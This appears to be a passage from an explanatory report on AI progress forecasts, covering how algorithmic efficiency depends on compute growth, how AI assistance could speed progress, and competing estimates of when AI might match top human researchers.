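The last column assumes an extreme case, in which researchers only find better algorithms because compute keeps growing. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that some efficiency gains depend on scale partly supports this assumption, but some models improved without more compute, so progress in algorithms probably depends on compute growth quite a bit less than the column assumes. All these figures are rough because nobody knows precisely how much extra compute helps.

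Help from AI could outweigh the slowdown. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress while compute grew 2.5-fold per year, the index would rise by about 19 points per year, a third faster than it has recently.

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, worked out what METR's findings would imply if nobody deliberately slows development. According to Globaia, if the speed-up was a single jump and the new pace continues, 2027 will see about two years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. If each improvement in AI also speeds up the next, the group's model gives four to five years' worth. All six authors expected an AI to match the best human AI researchers in 2027.

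Writers at the publication Scheme replied that a single jump fits METR's data equally well. If one larger training run caused that jump, they estimate that the real speed-up is 1.2- to 1.5-fold and that superintelligence would arrive around 2030 instead of 2027.
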